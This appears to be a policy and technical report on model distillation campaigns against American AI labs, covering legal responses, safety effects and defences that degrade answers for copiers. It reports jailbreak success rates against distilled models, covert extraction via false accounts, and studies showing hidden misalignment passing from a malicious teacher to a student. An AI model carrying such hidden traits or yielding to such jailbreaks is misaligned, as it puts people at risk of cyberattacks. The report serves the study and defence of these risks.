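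Even so, a developer can't build a leading model from another model's answers alone. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Moonshot would still have needed a base model, many chips and people who knew how to train at that size. In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to develop K3, but he didn't explain how the government knew. Fable was a recent release, so its answers could probably have shaped only the later stages of K3's training. Anthropic's September report is also less definite about whether Moonshot distilled Fable. It says Moonshot's relayed requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of models, and the only attempt on Fable it recounts in detail is Zhipu's.

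Measuring the contribution properly would require training the same model with and without the American models' answers, which only the Chinese developers could do. The missing evidence matters because the claims differ a lot. In February Anthropic wrote that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, a more modest and believable claim than "critical core". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular company.

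Chinese developers plausibly depend heavily on distillation for the coding and reasoning skills of 2026, but the published evidence doesn't show that it is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development as a whole. Blocking distillation could slow these developers considerably if the agencies are right, but if Toner is right, they would lose one of several advantages and might make up much of the difference through the others.

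### Replies from China

Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment in July. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Companies often don't respond to accusations, and their silence is weak evidence of whether the accusations are true.

Chinese commentators have objected mainly to how Americans describe the practice. In May, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argued that American laboratories were treating a "widely accepted industry technique" as theft and a national security threat. In July, state media discussed possible sanctions, as in China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026).

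The Fudan objection is correct about the technique, and American officials agree. But it doesn't address the use of false identities and stolen payment cards or the covert relaying of customer data, which would be wrong whatever the answers were used for.

### Washington's response

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google first responded by sharing information about copying campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum. They share less than they could, because competitors who exchange information risk breaking antitrust law. Toner reported that company lawyers advise limiting the exchange, and she asked the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. The antitrust agencies set a precedent in 2014, when they declared that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. Congress wrote that position into statute the next year.

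The White House set out its policy on 23 April 2026 in memorandum NSTM-4, signed by Kratsios. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), the memorandum commits the government to telling American companies about the tactics and actors involved, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models don't fully reproduce the originals but warned that they can perform comparably on selected tests at a much lower cost.

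NSTM-4 named no companies and imposed no penalties. The Next Web described it as a policy statement without the force of an executive order or regulation. The day after NSTM-4, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. GovExec (2026) reported that another memorandum, in June, directed defence and intelligence officials to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying.

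Penalties are the subject of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, also known as H.R. 8283, which two Republicans introduced in the House on 15 April. It would work in stages:

1. Within 180 days, the government would identify the foreign organisations that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the proxy services that had helped them.
2. It would publish their names on a list of attackers.
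3. The Commerce Department and a committee of officials from several departments would decide by majority vote whether to put them on the Entity List, which restricts the American goods and technology that a foreign organisation can receive.
4. The president could freeze their assets in the United States but wouldn't have to.

Just Security argues that making sanctions optional in the last stage lets the president offer to withhold them if the copying stops, which automatic sanctions would not allow. The first stage could be more useful for settling the facts, because it would require the government to issue its own report on the evidence rather than rely on what the affected companies choose to publish.

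The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby (2026), a site that tracks legislation. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost $35 million to carry out through 2031 (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In mid-October, Zhou found that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A month later, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass the bill and the government to pursue such listings (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

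An Entity List designation may not achieve much by itself. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, for other reasons, but the company could still access Claude through false accounts in the summer of 2026. A listing can make it harder for a company to obtain chips and buy from American suppliers, but proxy services sell accounts without checking the list.

A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is a bipartisan bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson (2026), in *bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the institute would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-source developers. One sponsor, Representative Pat Harrigan, fears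 that Chinese developers are content to stay six to twelve months behind and copy American work for 5 to 10% of the cost.

Congress is also considering limits on what the government buys. Zhou describes a House bill that would ban Chinese models from federal agencies and a section of the Senate's defence bill that would keep them out of the Defense Department. The Senate text also covers models derived from the banned ones, including by distillation. An American company that trained a small model on answers from Alibaba's Qwen might therefore be unable to sell it to the military.

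The firmest action so far concerns chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The rule could affect distillation, though that isn't its aim, because a copier needs chips to train a student model on millions of answers. IAPS, a think tank, had urged the White House in *AI Distillation Attacks* to address this link between chips and distillation after NSTM-4.

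### The legal footing

The simplest legal claim is breach of contract. The three leading American developers concluded that the campaigns broke their terms of service because the copiers were training competing models. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Anthropic has a clear complaint against someone who opened an account, but SenseTime bought its transcripts from vendors and may never have accepted Anthropic's terms for those conversations. Even a successful claim would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

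Trade secret law might reach further. Toner suggests that a court could treat distillation as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it lets a copier recreate a competitor's training data. But providers sell their models' answers to anyone who signs up, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 permits reverse engineering. The act also counts misrepresentation as improper, so a case might depend more on the copier's use of false identities than on the training. A provider would probably have a stronger claim over hidden reasoning traces than over ordinary answers, because it has at least tried to keep the traces secret.

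Copyright looks like the weakest legal claim against distillation. A federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that American copyright requires a human author, and a model's answer often has none. The claim would also be awkward for developers to make, because writers, artists and news organisations are suing several of them for training on work without permission. A developer that defends that training can't easily object to a rival training on its model's text.

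Prosecutors may not need any of these theories, because using stolen payment cards or account keys is a crime whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. Laws against this would cover much of what the proxy services do, but not a copier who paid honestly and broke only the terms of service.

### Who gains from stopping it?

The companies that complain about distillation sell models that compete with the ones Chinese developers give away. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee, found that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, customisable and nearly as good as the best. It also found that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Any measure that weakens Chinese models or keeps them out of the market would therefore help American incumbents and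 could raise costs for their customers.

Critics also have reason to be wary of how the companies use the accusation. Seth (2026) reports in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic cited distillation in July when it called for tighter controls on chip exports. In February, it had argued that much of China's rapid progress comes from copying, so people are wrong to take that progress as a sign that the controls have failed. This may be true, but almost nothing could count against the controls if slow Chinese progress shows that they work and fast progress shows that they need tightening. The argument needs good evidence of how much distillation contributes, and that evidence is still missing.

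Restricting distillation could also concentrate power within the United States. If nobody may learn from the leading models without permission, newcomers have to repeat more of the work that incumbents have already paid for, and a few companies will find it easier to keep the strongest abilities to themselves. Providers' rules for academics already favor incumbents, because they depend on whether the academics are building a competitor, which has little to do with whether their model is dangerous.

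Information sharing could add to the problem. Exchanging the technical signatures of fraudulent accounts is a narrow security measure, but if the three largest providers also agreed on whom to serve, they could shut out a legitimate rival. Any antitrust exemption's wording therefore matters, because it could determine whether such agreements are allowed.

Defenders of restrictions can reasonably reply that a company can profit from a true accusation, and that federal agencies have now made this one too. The copiers used fraud and exposed their own customers' private data, which would be wrong even if the American companies lost nothing. A copy that lacks the original's safeguards could also harm people who never bought either model. Officials have mostly directed their proposals at covert foreign campaigns. Kratsios praised open-weight models and ordinary distillation in the same statement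 that accused Moonshot, and the joint report recommends building an American alternative as well as penalizing illicit extraction.

This answer is a good defense of measures against false accounts, stolen keys and covert relays, which leave honest competitors alone, but a much weaker defense of terms that forbid every customer from training a rival model. An American start-up that paid for a frontier model's outputs and tested its own model carefully would also break those terms, and the security argument gives little reason to stop it.

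Toner adds that companies shouldn't use trade secret protection as an excuse to withhold information about risk, such as safety test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, or how far AI is speeding up their own research. Sharing this information would make the security case more credible, and she thinks companies could share most of it without helping a copier, because it overlaps very little with the methods and data they need to protect.

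## What safety would be gained if copying were harder?

Fraud and lost revenue would be reasons to stop covert distillation even if every student model were harmless. The safety argument claims more:

- students acquire dangerous skills from their teachers
- they don't acquire the safeguards
- the copies reach people who would misuse them and who couldn't do the same harm with something else
- defences prevent this, or delay it long enough to matter

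The argument needs all four claims, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Do dangerous skills pass to the student?

Most distillation experiments test mathematics, a very different skill from hacking. In November 2026, OpenAI published an experiment on cyber skills. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, gives the design and scores. The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked through programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the reasoning summaries that customers can see and the other on the full traces, which OpenAI hides. Both students then had a light round of reinforcement learning.

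| Test | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber skill. The scores are for students that could reason for up to about 520,000 tokens. When the limit was only about 16,000 tokens, the order reversed on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the student trained on full traces scoring 13.6%. Perhaps the latter had learned to think at length and reached the limit before finishing.

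The training tasks were defensive, but ExploitBench measures the ability to attack. This suggests that copying can be a safety risk even when the teacher refuses harmful requests. Anthropic designed the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 (separate models that screen its traffic) to block requests for ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, and tools for evading antivirus software, so a copier who asks for these should get nothing to train on. But defenders also need to find flaws and show that an attacker could use them, so a teacher that helps defenders will demonstrate much of what an attacker needs.

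The objection is stronger for skills with few legitimate uses, such as making a particular pathogen more dangerous. Even for these skills, a refusal in the final answer may not be enough. OpenAI warns that a model's hidden reasoning can contain information that its answer leaves out.

OpenAI's comparison shows how much full traces add beyond summaries. Measuring how much distillation itself adds to a student's skill would require a third student with the same reinforcement learning and no teacher. The summary student's rise from 1.5% to 30.6% on SEC-bench Pro suggests that reinforcement learning produced much of the gain, though distillation may have prepared the student to benefit from it.

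Javaheri and colleagues also found less value in the hidden traces. After reinforcement learning, a student trained on data easily available from current APIs had improved at reasoning as much as one trained on full hidden traces. The tasks may explain why OpenAI's result was different, or its light round of reinforcement learning may have been too short to close the gap. OpenAI plans to repeat its experiment with other students and training methods.

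### The Zhipu case

Zhipu, or Z.ai, is the closest thing to a real test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic's September report described a distillation campaign that Zhipu ran in June and July. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Claude Fable 5's score. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself.

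The timing suggests distillation, and the NSA, CISA and the FBI say distillation has significantly sped up development at companies including Z.ai. But eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as its June predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that Z.ai credits all of the improvement to more reinforcement learning and to synthetic training environments.

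Both explanations could be true. In February, Anthropic described copiers using Claude to write tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, so a model that learns by practice can still depend partly on another model. But the more of GLM-5.3's skill came from Z.ai's own practice environments, the less a defence applied to Claude's answers would have limited it.

People also disagree about how close student models come to matching their teachers. The White House memorandum of April described distilled models as inferior. A day later, Lebovic (2026) argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cyber skills as an example.

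The best independent measurement is of the next model in that line, GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, ran it on ExploitBench. It scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). That supports the White House, at least for this model. But it is limited comfort, because a student model can be dangerous without matching the best teacher model, and CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

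### Do the safeguards pass too?

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards, but gave no measurements. Part of the claim is true almost by definition, because a provider's account checks, monitoring and separate classifiers are not in the model's weights, and a student can't acquire them by training on the teacher's answers. Refusals can carry over, however, because they appear in those answers.

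Several tests show that models from accused companies are less well guarded. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI found that a version of R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals. The American models complied with 8%. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that never worked on Claude with its safeguards on. They work for a competitor, but CAISI doesn't, and its results for the earlier GLM-5.2 are more mixed:

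- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and public jailbreaks did little to change that.
- It never refused on ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step, without an openly malicious purpose.
- It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

These comparisons describe what an attacker can get, which is the right thing to measure for safety, but they don't isolate the effect of distillation. CAISI tested the American models as customers receive them, with their external classifiers on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any protections Z.ai's online service may have. An open-weight model trained without distillation would be at the same disadvantage.

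Kaiwen Zhou and colleagues found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that a Llama model distilled from R1 was less safe than the Llama it started from, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. So distillation can weaken a student's own refusals as well as fail to transfer the teacher's. This probably has little to do with the teacher, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless examples can have the same effect.

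A July 2026 study by the company CTGT is consistent with this. According to the security vendor Penligent, CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The student got better at finance, but CTGT found no statistically significant transfer of the teacher's tendency to respond selectively to sensitive prompts. Training data about finance would rarely show that behaviour.

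When the training data does include refusals, students can learn them, as the ChatGPT imitators did by accident. In *RealSafe-R1* (2025), Zhang, Zeng and colleagues taught refusals deliberately. They had R1 write 15,000 reasoning traces under instructions to refuse harmful requests, then trained R1's distilled models on them. The resulting models were safer and could still reason well. The method is cheap, so a copier who gets an unsafe student has usually either discarded the refusals or never collected them.

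The student's developer therefore has more influence over the student's safeguards than the teacher does. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing and gave selected security partners early access. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Critics told them that such protections are harder to enforce after people download the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restriction on access with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable cyber models.

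Z.ai could have made the same choices about a model it had developed without distillation. Making distillation harder would mainly affect when such a model becomes dangerous, and would do little to improve its safeguards.

### Copying a flawed teacher

A student may also acquire traits that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

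They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, and filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a student trained on a normal teacher's numbers.

Some mathematics helps explain this. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. For any prompt, let $J$ be the table of how much each output number moves when each weight moves. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the same base and trains to match these outputs, with squared error as its loss, shifts its weights in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this by $\Delta$ shows whether the student is moving towards the teacher:

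$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Training on lists of numbers can therefore change weights that affect what the student says about owls. A student with a different base model also has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. In the experiments, the effect mostly disappeared when the base models differed, although it did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which probably share a starting point.

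A Chinese developer that trains its own base model on Claude's answers is thus unlikely to pick up Claude's hidden traits in this way. The risk is greater for a developer that uses one fine-tuned version of a model to write training data for another, and for hobbyists who do the same with open-weight models. Defences against outside copiers wouldn't help either group. Visible faults, such as the misplaced confidence of the ChatGPT imitators, can pass to any student model.

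### Who would misuse the copies?

Anthropic worries about governments that would use distilled models for hacking, disinformation and surveillance, and about open-weight releases that would spread the same skills to anyone. In the first case, only the skill matters, because a government can ask a developer under its control for a version without refusals. According to CNAS, a government could also get the skill through industrial espionage or by adding computing power from smuggled chips, foreign data centres or domestic factories.

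Criminals gain more from an open-weight model, because few of them could train one. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that public jailbreaks achieved little, although a hacker who doesn't state a malicious purpose may not need a jailbreak. The forum discussions are also weaker evidence of misuse than an actual attack would be.

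Criminals already misuse the teachers as well. Anthropic's September report covers operations it acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, according to CyberScoop, the attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. So the copies add less danger than they would if the teachers' safeguards worked perfectly. But Anthropic can close an attacker's account and warn the victim, and it can do neither when the attacker runs a downloaded model.

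The copies also help people who defend systems. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not just a few companies with closed models. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Protection against copying that kept such skills out of open-weight models would keep them from defenders as well as malicious users.

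### How much delay would a defence buy?

Since rivals can develop the same skills independently, harder copying would at best delay them. The length of the delay depends on how quickly extra training data stops being useful. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose imitators would be 12 months behind the leading models without copying and are 6 months behind with it. A defence lets through a share $r$ of the data they used to collect. If the benefit of data follows a power law with exponent $a$, a common pattern in machine learning, the lag in months is

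$$\text{lag} = 12 - 6r^{a}$$

The imitators' lag is 6 months with all the data ($r=1$) and 12 months with none. An exponent $a$ of 1 means every answer is equally useful, and a smaller exponent means the first answers matter most. If $a = 0.2$ and 90% of the data is removed, the imitators keep 63% of the benefit of copying ($r^{a} = 0.1^{0.2} \approx 0.63$), and their lag grows from 6 months to about 8.2.

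| Exponent a | Delay from removing 90% of the data | Delay from removing 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no diminishing returns) | 5.4 months | 5.9 months |
| 0.5 | 4.1 months | 5.4 months |
| 0.2 | 2.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 0.1 | 1.2 months | 2.2 months |

At an exponent of 0.2, a provider would have to block about 97% of the data to remove even half of the benefit.

Nobody has published the right exponent for frontier skills, but the lower rows look more realistic. Student models have improved noticeably at reasoning with fewer than a thousand examples. A copier who can get only a tenth of the old volume would choose the most useful tenth, or buy the rest from another provider. But long coding and hacking tasks vary a lot and may need far more examples. The Frontier Model Forum says a student's abilities also depend on computing power, so limits on chips could change the result.

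The 12-month lag without copying is the least certain figure, because no one has observed these developers working without it. The 6-month lag with copying is roughly in line with CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. If the lag without copying were only 8 months, copying would save these developers 2 months, and removing 90% of the data at an exponent of 0.2 would delay them by about three weeks.

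For as long as the defence kept working, each new skill would reach imitators a month or two later than it otherwise would. These delays would not add up from one model to the next.

### What defenders could do with the time

In cybersecurity, even a few months' lead can be valuable. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before comparable models were widely available. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single run that confirmed 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million at API prices, or less than $1,300 per flaw.

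Finding software flaws may now take less time than installing the fixes. People have to review each patch, release it and get it onto machines that may go months without an update. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests this situation by giving the model both the vulnerable program and the patch. If a model that can turn patches into attacks becomes freely available two months later than it otherwise would, more machines will have been updated by then.

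The benefit of delaying imitators depends on defenders having the strongest models in the meantime. If a provider also withholds a skill from defenders, the delay achieves much less.

In biology, fewer defenses can be put in place quickly. Two months might be enough for companies that sell synthetic DNA to tighten their screening of orders, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

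## Can answers be altered so that they teach a copy less?

A provider that can't keep copiers out could still try to make the answers they collect less useful for training. In September 2026 the American agencies recommended altering the answers given to suspected copiers, and since 2025 researchers have published about ten methods for doing so. All of them are meant to produce answers that a person can use but that teach a student model very little.

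### Choosing words that teach badly

A language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to push a teacher model towards words that would make a student model trained on them worse.

The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a stand-in, a small model of its own with weights $\theta$. It also picks a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and a loss $\ell(\theta)$ that measures how badly the stand-in performs at it. For each word $w$ that the teacher might write next, the provider wants to know how that loss would change if the stand-in took one training step on $w$:

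$$\Delta(w) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta\,\nabla \log p_\theta(w)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla \log p_\theta(w)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make $w$ more likely, and $\eta$ is the step size. If $\Delta(w)$ is positive, training on $w$ would make the stand-in worse at mathematics.

Nobody could compute this directly while a customer waits. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, and each would need its own training step and its own mathematics test before the teacher could write a single word. But for small steps, the change is close to a product of two directions:

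$$\frac{\Delta(w)}{\eta} \approx \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(w)$$

Because the product is the same in either order, the provider can make the stand-in slightly worse at mathematics and see which words it becomes more likely to write. Training the stand-in on those words would make it worse at mathematics.

In practice, the method has three steps:

1. Before serving anyone, the provider computes the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ once. It saves a second copy of the stand-in with weights $\theta + \delta g$, where $\delta$ is tiny.
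2. At each word, it runs both copies on the text so far and compares their probabilities: $\hat\Delta(w) = \big[\log p_{\theta+\delta g}(w) - \log p_\theta(w)\big]/\delta$.
3. It adds the result to the teacher's own preference and draws the next word from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(w)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(w)\Big)$$

$T$ is the temperature, as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher answers normally.

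Suppose the teacher is working out how many eggs are in three boxes of four, and only three words can come next. "Multiply" would begin an explanation, "Twelve" would skip to the answer, and "fiber" is nonsense. The numbers below are invented and use $\delta = 0.01$ and $T = 1$.

| | Multiply | Twelve | fiber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in's probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Probability in the worsened copy | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.103 |
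| Adjustment $\hat\Delta$ | −1.0 | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Teacher, λ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Teacher, λ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Teacher, λ = 1 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

At the middle setting the teacher often skips the explanation, and at the strongest it writes nonsense half the time.

Something similar happened in the real experiments. The teacher was the 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the stand-in was a small Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. When the teacher scored 82%, a sample solution to a problem about a girl saving for a wallet reads almost normally but ends by calling her "Stingy Betty". At 71%, another opens by repeating "fiber" and apologising that it can only help with XML requests, then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, most of the sample is unreadable.

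Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with raising the temperature, which also degrades the text. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect with the teacher still at 70%. Allouah and colleagues later tested antidistillation sampling at a milder setting. On the school math problems in GSM8K, the teacher's accuracy fell from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. On the competition problems in MATH, the teacher lost less than a percentage point and the student fell from 15% to 9%.

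Those results look promising, but any disruption to the answers may produce part of the effect. To check this, Savani and colleagues shuffled the adjustments at random among the words and described this version as a strong baseline.

### Retraining, rewriting, blending and steering

DOGe, another method from 2025, changes the teacher itself. As Ma and colleagues describe it, the provider fine-tunes only the teacher's final layer, aiming to keep answers correct while making the word probabilities as different as possible from a stand-in student's. This adds no delay when the teacher answers, but the provider can't adjust the method's strength without retraining. It also lowers the quality of the text. When Ma and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of reasoning traces from 1 to 5, the originals scored 4.01, antidistillation sampling 2.71 and DOGe 2.40.

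Their own method doesn't change the teacher model, but has a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite its finished reasoning. To choose an instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates and trained three small student models on the text each one produced. They kept the instruction that most reduced the students' learning, which was to use obscure, formal and highly technical language.

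| Student and test | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Final answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2% | 5.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4% | 8.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2% | 13.7% | 10.4% |

Every student scored below 20% on both tests, although the two Llama students had also scored below 20% on MATH with the original traces. The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6%.

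The teacher improved because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected its mistakes, but the provider of a frontier model has no larger model to use. The defence was also weaker when the rewriter was no bigger than the teacher, with the student scoring 30.2% instead of 8.6%.

The GSM8K result has a more serious problem. Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the rewritten traces Ma and colleagues had released for that test had fallen from 240 words to 2, so the rewriter had mostly deleted the reasoning. This would explain why the students did little better than students trained on final answers alone. It also fits another experiment, in which Ma and colleagues asked the teacher to solve the problems directly in obscure technical language. Students trained on those solutions came within 3% of students trained on ordinary ones, so obscure language by itself probably does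 little to hinder learning.

The deletion doesn't affect the teacher's measured accuracy, because the test checks only the final answer. A customer who wanted to follow the solution would have received almost nothing. The MATH traces may be fuller, since the grading model scored a sample of them at 3.83, close to the score for the originals.

Product-of-Experts sampling, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, is simpler than antidistillation sampling. It blends the teacher's probabilities with the stand-in's:

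$$p(w) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(w)^{1-\gamma}\; p_\theta(w)^{\gamma}$$

In the egg example, with $\gamma = 0.65$, the three words get probabilities of 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08, each between the probabilities the two models give it. The method makes the teacher less likely to write words to which it gives a much higher probability than the stand-in does, because a student probably has the most to learn from those. Nonsense stays rare because both models give it a low probability. The method needs no gradient, and on GSM8K it made the teacher take 1.64 times as long to answer, compared with 2.93 times for antidistillation sampling.

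These methods alter everyone's answers unless the provider can tell who is copying. Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume that it can, and alter answers only for users it has flagged. They had a teacher, Gemma-3-12B, answer 200 problems normally and again in a chosen style. Subtracting the average internal activity of the normal answers from that of the styled ones gives a direction $\hat v$, which they scale to length 1. While the teacher writes for a flagged user, they add some of this direction to the numbers $x$ at one of its middle layers:

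$$\tilde x = x + \alpha \lVert x \rVert \hat v$$

The strength of the push is $\alpha$, and multiplying by the length of $x$ keeps the push in proportion to $x$. Four styles were used: rough notes, irrelevant digressions, false starts that the teacher later corrects, and heavy jargon. The provider can use a secret key to pick a new style for each request, so the copier can't undo the changes by filtering out a single pattern.

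The mixture lowered most students' accuracy by about 6 to 12% and added little delay. Digressions alone cut one student's GSM8K accuracy by up to 32%. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell much less.

A light paraphrasing program didn't restore what the students had lost. But when Ngo and Chattopadhyay had Qwen2.5-14B rewrite the answers in a plain, direct tone, the students learned easily from them again. Answers with digressions, false starts or jargon became particularly good training material, perhaps because they were longer and more detailed.

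The flagging also has to catch most of a copier's requests. When half of the training answers came from steered requests, the students did about as well as with none, and they did markedly worse only at three quarters. A copier that keeps half of its accounts unflagged would therefore lose almost nothing.

### Nine simple defences compared

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine versions of simpler defences on mathematics, coding and conversation, whereas most papers test a new method on one kind of problem. The copier sent each of 10,000 prompts once to the teacher, Qwen3-14B, and trained the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on whatever came back. The table gives the strongest version of each defence.

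| Defence | Student's mathematics | Student's coding | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Teacher's mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | about 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | about 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | about 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

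Removing the reasoning was the only change that clearly worked, and only for mathematics, where it left the student worse than before any distillation. Paraphrasing did nothing useful. Deliberately wrong answers harmed the provider's customers far more than the copier, which is consistent with the earlier experiments in which students learned from incorrect traces.

Removing the reasoning lowered the teacher's score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd, because cutting it after the teacher has finished should leave a correct answer correct. The removal step may often have lost or damaged the answer as well. If so, some of the student's drop came from bad answers rather than missing reasoning, and the study's best result overstates what removing reasoning can do.

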